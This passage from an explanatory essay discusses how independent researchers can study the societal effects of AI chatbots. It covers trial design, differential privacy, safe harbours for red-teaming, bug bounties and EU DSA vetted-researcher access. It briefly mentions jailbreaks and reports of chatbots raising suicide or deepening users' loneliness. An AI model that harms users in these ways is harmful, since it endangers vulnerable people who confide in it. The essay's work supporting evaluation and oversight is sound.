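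A researcher with an ordinary account can tell the app about an argument with a friend, return the next evening and see whether it mentions the argument. With protected research accounts, she could run 500 scripted users for a month, with the app's memory turned on for half of them, and count how often the app discourages them from making up with the friend. A large difference between the two groups would be a warning sign, but the experiment wouldn't measure whether real users lose friends.

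The company might publish figures showing that people with memory on talk to the app for 40 minutes a day and everyone else for 25. These wouldn't measure loneliness, and the people who turned memory on may already have been the most enthusiastic users. If the company ran the researcher's questions on its data, she could learn whether mentions of being alone increase after people turn memory on. But people may confide more in an app they trust more, so these mentions could increase even if nobody was lonelier.

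Reading full histories in a secure facility would sometimes help her tell the difference. She might notice that a man who used to talk about his football team every week no longer does. He may have left the team or just stopped talking about it.

Measuring loneliness properly requires asking users. If they agree to link a questionnaire to their records, a researcher can see who became lonelier and how those people had used the memory feature. She still can't tell whether memory was the cause, because users chose whether to turn it on. The company's change log might help. If it showed that the app introduced memory in Canada two months before the United States, she could compare the two countries over those months, which would be a fairer test than comparing users who turned memory on with those who didn't.

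The best test is for the company to turn on memory for a random half of consenting users and ask both halves the same questions at the start and three months later. The researcher would still want the change log, in case the company changed the app midway, as Facebook did during the 2020 election study. She would also want the company's internal studies, because it may have already run this trial.

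Outsiders can sometimes randomise who uses a feature without the company's help or permission. If users can switch off an AI product's memory, a university could pay a random half of its volunteers to do so. However, the volunteers would know which group they were in, and some would switch it back on.

The number of people that such a trial needs depends mainly on how small an effect it has to detect. For two equal groups, a standard approximation is:

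*people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²*

Here *d* is the difference between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if memory had no effect, there would still be a 5% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that if the true difference were *d*, there would be an 80% chance of detecting it.

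Suppose scores on a loneliness questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points. The trial needs about 390 people per group to detect a difference of 2 points (0.2 standard deviations) and about 6,300 per group to detect half a point (0.05 standard deviations), because detecting an effect a quarter of the size requires sixteen times as many people. Using each person's starting score in the analysis reduces these numbers, by about half if starting and final scores have a correlation of 0.7.

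A university could recruit 780 people for the smaller trial but would struggle to find 12,600 for the larger one. If the same share finished as in the OpenAI and MIT trial, fewer than four in ten, the larger trial would have to start with about 32,600 people. The company could recruit that many if one in sixty of its users accepted an invitation in the app.

An average difference of half a point can matter because it can hide large effects on a few people. If memory made one user in twenty lonelier by 10 points and didn't affect anyone else, the average difference would be half a point. A trial with 390 people per group would miss a difference that small about nine times in ten. Meta's study of people who left Facebook showed that real effects can be about this small.

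### Privacy and rare harms

Even the larger trial could show only that memory made people lonelier on average, not which people it affected. To find them, an evaluator has to look at smaller and smaller groups, which makes individuals easier to identify.

Users have reason to care who has access to their conversations. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and 35% their finances.

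Each person also judged 30 invented scenarios in which someone shared their conversations. They found sharing more acceptable if they had consented, or if the company had made the conversations anonymous or removed identifying details. Neither the recipient (a hospital, a university researcher or a technology company) nor the purpose (research or advertising) made a detectable difference. People may react differently to a real request, and the survey could have missed small differences. But academics shouldn't assume that users will be happy to share their chats just because a university asks.

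The usual protection is a minimum group size, such as the 100 people that OpenAI required in its study of occupations. Such a minimum hides less when a product has more users. A harm that affects one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users affects 80,000 people, well above the minimum. But if the homework tutor has 3,000 pupils, the same rule would hide any harm that affected fewer than one pupil in thirty. Anthropic now plans to raise its own minimum, after Imperial College tried to identify users. This will protect people better but also hide more rare cases.

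A minimum group size also doesn't protect people completely. Suppose a researcher asks how many of the 101 users in a small town have mentioned depression, and the answer is 37. She then asks about the 100 of them who are under 80, and the answer is 36. Both groups meet the minimum, but she now knows that the one user aged 80 or over has mentioned depression.

A data clean room, like the one in OpenAI's study of occupations, can reduce this risk because someone has to approve each calculation. That person might notice that two requests differ by one user, but could easily miss it among hundreds of requests, especially if the two came from different teams.

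**Differential privacy** deals with the problem by adding a small random number to each result. If the company reports 41 and then 29 when the true counts are 37 and 36, subtracting one from the other reveals almost nothing about the oldest user. The company sets the strength of the protection with a number called ε (epsilon). Adding or removing one person's records can change the probability of any particular result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.718. With an ε of 0.1, that is about 10%. At that setting, a common version of the method changes a total by about 10 on average if each person counts only once. Repeated questions weaken the protection unless the company adds larger random numbers.

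Differential privacy, like a minimum group size, works better for common patterns than for rare ones. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 12,000 people with signs of suicidal planning, but in a count of eight pupils at one school, it could make the problem disappear or look twice as bad.

One way around this is to apply the limits only to what leaves the company. A clinician or an approved researcher could read the eight conversations in a secure facility and report that the problem exists, without publishing the school's name or the exact number. A stranger would then read what the pupils wrote, but Christakis found that the providers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek can all let people read consumer conversations, for purposes such as safety and quality. Users who object to outside researchers reading their chats may not realise that the company's own reviewers can already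 do so.

Christakis proposes that companies offer a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as mental health, with fast deletion, no training on the conversations, and little routine access by staff. This would better protect people who confide in a chatbot, but it would also make some of the most worrying conversations the hardest to study. Companies could let users donate particular conversations to research, although people in the worst distress may be the least likely to do so.

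### Terms of service and safe harbours

An evaluator who needs only an account still has to accept the company's terms of service. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google prohibit harmful content about suicide or self-harm. A researcher who poses as a suicidal teenager to test whether one of their chatbots will encourage suicide is therefore trying to produce content that the terms forbid.

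Other clauses can affect research on users. OpenAI bans customers from using its services to infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. A researcher who used its models to look for frustration in pupils' chats with the homework tutor might be in breach. Anthropic bans deceptive techniques that distort behaviour by impairing people's decisions. This could affect psychology experiments, which often have to mislead participants about their purpose. Davidson and colleagues did not interview researchers, so they can't say how many studies such clauses have stopped. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would allow genuine research with ethical oversight.

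Companies sometimes act against researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, who had been investigating whether its image generator plagiarised. The paper's account of researchers' fears comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. It leaves out anyone already deterred by the terms of service, so it can't show how common the problem is.

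Companies may also cite privacy when they stop research. In a New York University study, volunteers installed a browser extension to share the political adverts they saw on Facebook. Facebook argued that the study violated a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. According to Nicholas, the commission disagreed and criticised Facebook for using the order "as a pretext to advance other aims".

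Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company would not sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow published rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other users' data alone. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would offer an appeal and restore any account it had suspended by mistake. Researchers need both because a company can end a study by closing an account, without going to court.

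Criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, so anyone who stole data or broke the disclosure rules would lose it. This works well for lawsuits, because a court can look back at what happened, but less well for suspensions, because a company may have to decide within minutes whether an account asking for self-harm instructions belongs to a researcher. The paper therefore suggests that universities and non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, though these institutions could still leave out critics who lack the right connections.

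The paper also objects to companies keeping the sole right to decide who has acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then did. A company with that right could withdraw protection from anyone whose finding it disliked. Companies also cannot promise immunity from criminal law, which matters to anyone testing whether an image generator will produce child abuse material.

Researchers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors for a standard report form and a central body that would pass reports to everyone affected and, after a delay, inform the public. The form would record the system, the time, how to reproduce the flaw and, where possible, how often it occurs. The central body matters because many products can share a flaw. If the homework tutor encourages self-harm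 because of the laboratory's model, dozens of other apps may do the same, and a researcher who tells only the tutoring company will not reach their developers.

This system borrows from software security, where a researcher can usually show a flaw by repeating a few steps. It would suit a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in one reply out of ten, but it would be harder to use for a companion app that makes people lonelier over six months, because nobody can reproduce that effect by typing a prompt.

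Companies have only partly adopted these ideas. OpenAI responded to a draft of the 2024 paper by extending its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major model developer offered comprehensive protection.

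In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to exempt researchers from some restrictive terms, and to support them if someone else sues. Neither the announcement nor CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named an organisation that had adopted it. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but being a customer doesn't mean agreeing to these terms. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside security research. OpenAI chooses the members of its testing network and commissions their work. Some members work as little as five to ten hours a year.

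Companies have been more willing to pay for reports of specific flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards people who find flaws such as a way to trick its agents into leaking a user's data. The program excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, though OpenAI sometimes invites researchers to look for them privately. It may consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm and can be fixed with specific steps. The announcement doesn't mention protection from lawsuits or suspension. Meta's bounties cover catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Neither company's bounties are much use for research on effects such as loneliness.

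HackerOne's safe harbour also covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. The homework tutor's makers could therefore authorise a university to test their app, but they couldn't give permission on behalf of the laboratory whose model generates the replies.

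## Who grants access and who checks the evaluators

A company can decide which outsiders may use its records, as Anthropic did when it picked METR, Stanford and Oxford for its pilot. A regulator can make that decision and order the company to comply. An independent body can act as a go-between, as Social Science One did for Facebook and academics.

A company can act quickly and knows what data it has. Anthropic's pilot produced early results in about six months. But a company can also refuse anyone, and the public rarely hears about refused studies. A regulator can overrule a refusal, but it has to find out what records exist and follow a procedure that will survive a court challenge. An intermediary may have no stake in the findings, but without legal powers it has to accept the data the company supplies, as Social Science One did with Facebook's faulty dataset.

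The European Union is trying two of these gatekeepers at once under the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. Platforms vet researchers who want data that is already public on their services, and national regulators vet those who want any other data, according to a guide from the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre.

### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

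The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission, which enforces those rules, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category that previously included only Google Search and Bing. The designation rests on OpenAI's own figure of 159.1 million monthly users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). A spokesperson confirmed in a statement reported by PYMNTS that OpenAI's EU figures count only people who use ChatGPT to search.

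The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can search the web. The Commission could have called it a platform, like Facebook, but Stan (2026) notes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were someone else's material, since platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload.

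The law gives OpenAI four months to comply with the extra duties, counted from the day the European Commission notifies it. Four months from 31 August is 31 December, which matches the end of December date given by PPC Land and is practically the same as "by January 2027" in the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* gave the end of November, which is a month early. In early December 2026, the extra duties did not yet apply to OpenAI.

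It is less clear whether the duties cover conversations that involve no search. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, says the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when they discuss whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the law more broadly. The DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think the chat function could be one. Even if it isn't, they argue, OpenAI would have to examine how the model's design affects the information it gives people.

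The law therefore covers the search function, and probably the model behind it, at least where the model affects search. Whether it also covers ordinary conversations is unsettled. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is partly a platform, because it stores what users type and the custom versions they build, and that OpenAI should assess the risks of both the search and platform functions. The Commission will have to take a position once it starts supervising OpenAI, and a court may have to rule if OpenAI objects. Until then, a researcher who wants to study people who confide in ChatGPT every night can't be sure that the law supports her request for access.

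The size threshold also leaves out most AI products. The homework tutor has 3,000 pupils, and the 28 designated services include no dedicated companion app. But the DSA can apply to AI features inside a designated service. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot built into X.

### What OpenAI will have to do

Under Article 34, OpenAI must assess the systemic risks from ChatGPT's design, functioning or use. It must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The law lists illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors, and users' physical and mental well-being. OpenAI must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. A study of loneliness or emotional dependence would fit this list better than a study of job losses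 among young programmers, which would fit badly because the list doesn't mention employment.

Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year, which the company pays for. The company also chooses the auditor, subject to some limits:

- The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to in the next 12.
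- The same auditor can't do these audits for the company for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee can't depend on the result.
- The auditor needs proven expertise and objectivity, and the company must provide the data and access to premises that the audit requires.

The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out, or why it won't.

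These limits prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest. But Gujarat's pollution auditors also had to change clients periodically, and many kept reporting false readings until the researchers changed who chose and paid them. Under the DSA, the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The Commission already charges designated services an annual fee for supervision and could collect money for a central pool of auditors in the same way, but the EU would have to change the law to assign them by lottery.

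A DSA audit also tests whether a company has complied with the law rather than measuring its product's effects. An auditor might check that OpenAI looked seriously into emotional dependence without finding out how many users are dependent.

The public will have to wait until spring 2028 to read OpenAI's first risk assessment if the company uses all the time the rules allow. OpenAI must complete the assessment by the compliance date, but the first audit can take about another year, and the company then has up to three months to publish both reports. Companies already under these rules publish their reports each year around the end of November. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found those reports so long and legalistic that their publication built a tool for searching them with an AI assistant.

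### How a researcher gets approval

Article 40 gives outsiders a way to check some of this earlier. A **vetted researcher** is someone whom a regulator has approved to receive a large platform's non-public data for a particular study. OpenAI's European headquarters is in Dublin, so the decision belongs to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. A guide by the law firm Matheson describes the procedure, which for ChatGPT would go roughly like this:

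1. The researcher applies to the Irish regulator or to the one in her own country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards the application.
2. The Irish regulator decides whether she meets the legal conditions. According to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*, regulators have 80 working days to check an application and draw up a request.
3. If she qualifies, the regulator sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" that sets out what data it must provide.
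4. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator has another 15 to answer. If they still disagree, they can try mediation.
5. The researcher and the company sign any necessary agreements, and she gets the data.
6. The regulator keeps checking that she meets the conditions, and can end her access if she doesn't.

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions for access. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, and disclose their funding. They must be able to keep the data secure, and show that the study needs the data they request for as long as they request it. The study must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge what companies are doing about them. Researchers must also publish the results free of charge.

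A company can ask for changes only by claiming that it doesn't have the data, or that handing it over would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data or a substitute that would serve the purpose. OpenAI couldn't refuse on the grounds that a study was badly designed or would make ChatGPT look dangerous. According to Matheson, a company that thinks the researcher has no right to any data may need to appeal under Irish broadcasting law, which has tight deadlines.

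Even a successful applicant can only get data that already exists. Article 40 doesn't let her ask OpenAI to turn off ChatGPT's memory for a random half of its users. But companies constantly run experiments of this kind, known as A/B tests, to choose between versions of a feature. If OpenAI had tested memory this way and kept records of what users did next, she might get a similar result from those records. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that researchers asked for data on A/B tests while the EU was working out the rules.

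She would first have to know that the test had taken place. Companies must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but these are still superficial, according to Bruns's notes from a conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. The academics in Meta's election project also had difficulty asking for data they had never heard of.

### The first year of vetted access

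These rules took effect on 29 October 2025 (Agence Europe, *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data*, 2025). *Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes 27 requests that researchers made across all EU countries in 2024, before the detailed procedure existed. None produced meaningful data, and one authority said it couldn't accept requests in a foreign language.

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application for TikTok data made on the day the new portal opened. The applicants wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator turned them down on 19 February 2026 for failing five of the seven conditions. They worked full time at two Dutch universities but failed to prove that they qualified as vetted researchers, because their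 documents were not in an official language of Ireland. The regulator also found that they had not said enough about their commercial independence, data security, choice of data, or plans for publication.

Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for some of this. They had treated the form like a grant application, but it was a legal procedure that needed lawyers and data protection staff from the start. They also applied before the Irish regulator had issued its guidance. One early refusal doesn't prove the system obstructs research. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot that covered how these requests should work, so a less specialised team could easily have made the same mistakes.

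Other early applicants also had little success. PPC Land reports that by the end of 2025, researchers had withdrawn six of the eight data access applications made to Germany's regulator. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported 49 applications across the EU by 19 May, which regulators were still assessing. On 16 September, almost eleven months after the rules took effect, Bruns noted that regulators had not approved any.

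Bruns's account is more likely to be right than that of Vermeulen and Lemoine, who wrote in early September that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says only that the group was requesting access.

Part of the problem is that many companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), and it is now responsible for ChatGPT too.

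Companies have approved more researchers than regulators have, though only for public data. In separate conference notes, Bruns reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three quarters. Some of these figures come from researchers who chose to report their results, but the difference is large for two companies under the same law and suggests that a researcher's chances depend heavily on the company she wants to study.

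The Commission has had more success pressuring companies. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including failing to give researchers proper access to public data. On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix this and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Researchers may have to wait until January 2027 to find out whether the fine improved their access. An AI company could replace its main model several times during a case that long.

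Public data may not help much with ChatGPT, because its conversations, unlike posts on X, are private unless users share them. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that researchers will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on its interface. That would cover shared links, like those in the ShareChat collection, but not private conversations.

### The AI Act's code of practice

The EU's AI Act, a separate law, sets rules for developers of general-purpose models. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to help show they comply. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. It requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator. After release, signatories must also give some outside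 evaluators free access for research, and must not retaliate against them for testing in good faith and publishing what they find. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues had asked for.

The chapter is mainly about dangerous capabilities. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to a societal effect, but the code focuses on the deliberate distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among powerful decision-makers, which does not clearly cover a chatbot that gradually makes a lonely man lonelier.

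Developers must also consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, for example to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They make the first judgement about which are serious enough to assess further. A developer could decide to study emotional dependence under the code, but an outsider can't use the code to demand users' conversations. Researchers can seek usage data through the DSA and evaluators can seek access to the model through the code, but neither the DSA nor the code gives anyone the right to run a trial on users.

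### Reports and inspectors in the United States

American states have concentrated on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on these procedures and on how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. The office will publish the data. Washington State's HB 2225, from the 2026 session, requires operators to publish a similar count on their own websites.

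The number of referrals is hard to interpret. It could double because the share of users in danger doubled, because the app got better at detecting them, or because the app had twice as many users. An app that detected no one would report zero, even if many of its users were in danger. The number would be more informative if operators also had to report how many users they had and how often their systems missed or wrongly flagged someone.

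Earlier drafts of SB 243 would have required regular third-party audits and a count of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Legislators removed both before the final vote. The count would have shown whether the pattern described in the Raine family's court filings was common. The final law lets people sue if a violation harms them, so some records may still come out in court. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, also requires a procedure for users in danger but does not require a report or an audit.

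The main proposals in Congress deal with the most advanced models. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

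An evaluator working inside the company could learn things that an outsider would have to guess, such as which studies managers had cancelled and what changed in last week's update. Whether this would help people study societal effects depends on the evaluator's instructions. An evaluator told to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release may not check whether pupils are learning less algebra. The proposals also wouldn't cover the homework tutor's makers, because they don't train an advanced model.

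### Rules for the people doing the checking

Outsiders can misuse access too. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to a political consultancy. Chatbot conversations would be even more revealing.

The main safeguards differ between a DSA auditor, a vetted researcher, and the teams in Anthropic's pilot:

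| | DSA auditor | Vetted researcher | Anthropic's partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the choice | The company | The regulator, from those who apply | The company |
| Who pays | The company | The researcher's own funders | The company paid for runs on its data |
| Conflicts of interest | Limits on other work, length of service and fees | Independence from commercial interests; disclosed funding | No outside body decides |
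| Publication | The company publishes the report and can remove confidential parts | The researcher must publish | The teams publish after a limited company review |

None of the three needs a licence to evaluate AI. Since 2002, the United States has had an oversight board that registers the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. A similar body for AI could repeat a sample of evaluations and publish the results, much as the engineering colleges rechecked readings in Gujarat. If it licensed evaluators, it would have to avoid shutting out journalists and campaigners, who have found many faults in algorithms without a licence. Licences make more sense for people who read private conversations than for people who test a product through an ordinary account.

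Regulators can easily require evaluators to disclose their funding, but disclosure isn't enough to make them independent. A professor with an OpenAI grant and a professor who hopes to sell a rival tutoring product both have a commercial interest, and a regulator has to decide whether either interest is disqualifying. The rules deal less with other motives, such as wanting a striking result or a campaign victory. Evaluators who register their main questions in advance, as OpenAI and MIT did in their trial, have less freedom to pick a convenient answer afterwards.

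*Feedback on the Draft Delegated Regulation on Data Access* warned that companies often require researchers to submit their work before publication, supposedly to check for personal data. It asked the EU to protect researchers' freedom to publish without a company's approval. If the regulator checked for personal data instead, the company wouldn't see the work early. Reviewers also can't check the findings, Goanta and Iamnitchi point out, if a contract forbids researchers to share sensitive data with anyone else. A regulator could let a second vetted team repeat the analysis in the same secure facility.

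Data security requirements can also exclude applicants. Bruns lists what applicants need, including the ISO 27001 and 27002 security standards, a data management plan and a data protection impact assessment. Large universities have staff for this, but a parents' charity probably doesn't. The charity may not count as a research organisation either, so it would need a university partner.

The company and the researcher can both contest the regulator's decisions, but the company has more resources. OpenAI can hire a law firm to fight a request. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied through the Dutch regulator and learned only afterwards that its opinion was not binding and that Irish law governed the decision. A quick, free review of refusals would help researchers, particularly when the refusal is for a fault such as a missing translation.

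### Cost, secrecy, surveillance and political pressure

Companies object to the cost. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which supports ChatGPT's designation, cites estimates for a single large platform ranging from $150 million (from a technology trade association's research arm) to €260 million a year (from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation). These estimates cover compliance with the whole law, not just evaluation. Even the higher one comes to about €1.63 a year for each of ChatGPT's search users in the EU.

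The same rules could ruin a tutoring company of a dozen people. Verfassungsblog cites research finding that the EU's data protection law, which applies to firms of every size, cut profits by 12.1% at small IT firms and 4.6% at large ones. The DSA avoids this problem with its 45-million-user threshold, but it then misses small products that may be harmful. A small company could instead have duties that cost little, such as keeping a log of changes and giving approved researchers test accounts, and take on more if the researchers find something worrying.

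Trade secrets are a more serious concern for AI companies than for social networks. Bruns reports that platforms called their data too sensitive to trust to researchers, although they regularly sell the same data to customers. OpenAI has a better argument, since a competitor could train a model on a large set of ChatGPT conversations. But a researcher studying loneliness can analyze conversations in a secure facility and leave with only a table of results, which would be of little use for training a rival chatbot. The DSA allows for this by requiring a company that cites trade secrets to propose an alternative.

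The objection about surveillance is harder to answer, because users didn't write their conversations for a regulator or a university. A government that could read chatbot records on the pretext of safety might use them to look for critics or migrants. Under the DSA, the regulator approves a specific study, and the data go to a researcher who must show that she needs them. Inspectors inside a company could have much wider access, so any law creating such inspectors should forbid them to pass users' conversations to the police or other agencies without a court order. An intermediary would help here too, because it could hold the approved data and run the calculations without giving the government or the researcher a copy.

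This would still leave some users with no say. Asking for consent solves that problem but brings back the selection bias of donated conversations. A reasonable compromise is to use totals without individual consent, if the privacy protections are strong, and to ask permission before a researcher reads a person's full history or sends them a questionnaire.

Companies can also influence the regulators that supervise them, and so can politicians. The Commission, which alone enforces the DSA's strictest rules, is a political body. According to Verfassungsblog, the United States has imposed visa bans on people involved in EU technology regulation and was preparing a trade investigation. The Commission could be tempted to treat an American company leniently to avoid tariffs, or harshly to show that it wouldn't give in to such pressure. Inspectors who work inside companies face subtler pressure,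 because they see the same staff every day and may hope to get a job there.

The record so far doesn't suggest that the Commission has stopped enforcing the law. PPC Land lists fines in 2026 of €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress. But both companies are Chinese-owned, so their fines are weak evidence of how the Commission will treat OpenAI. The fine on X is better evidence, though X is only one company.

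Verfassungsblog suggests that the EU consider independent oversight of these cases. Even without a new body, regulators could make favouritism easier to detect by publishing every data application they refuse, with the reasons and the name of the company concerned. Outsiders know why the Irish regulator refused the TikTok study because Goanta and Iamnitchi chose to write about it.
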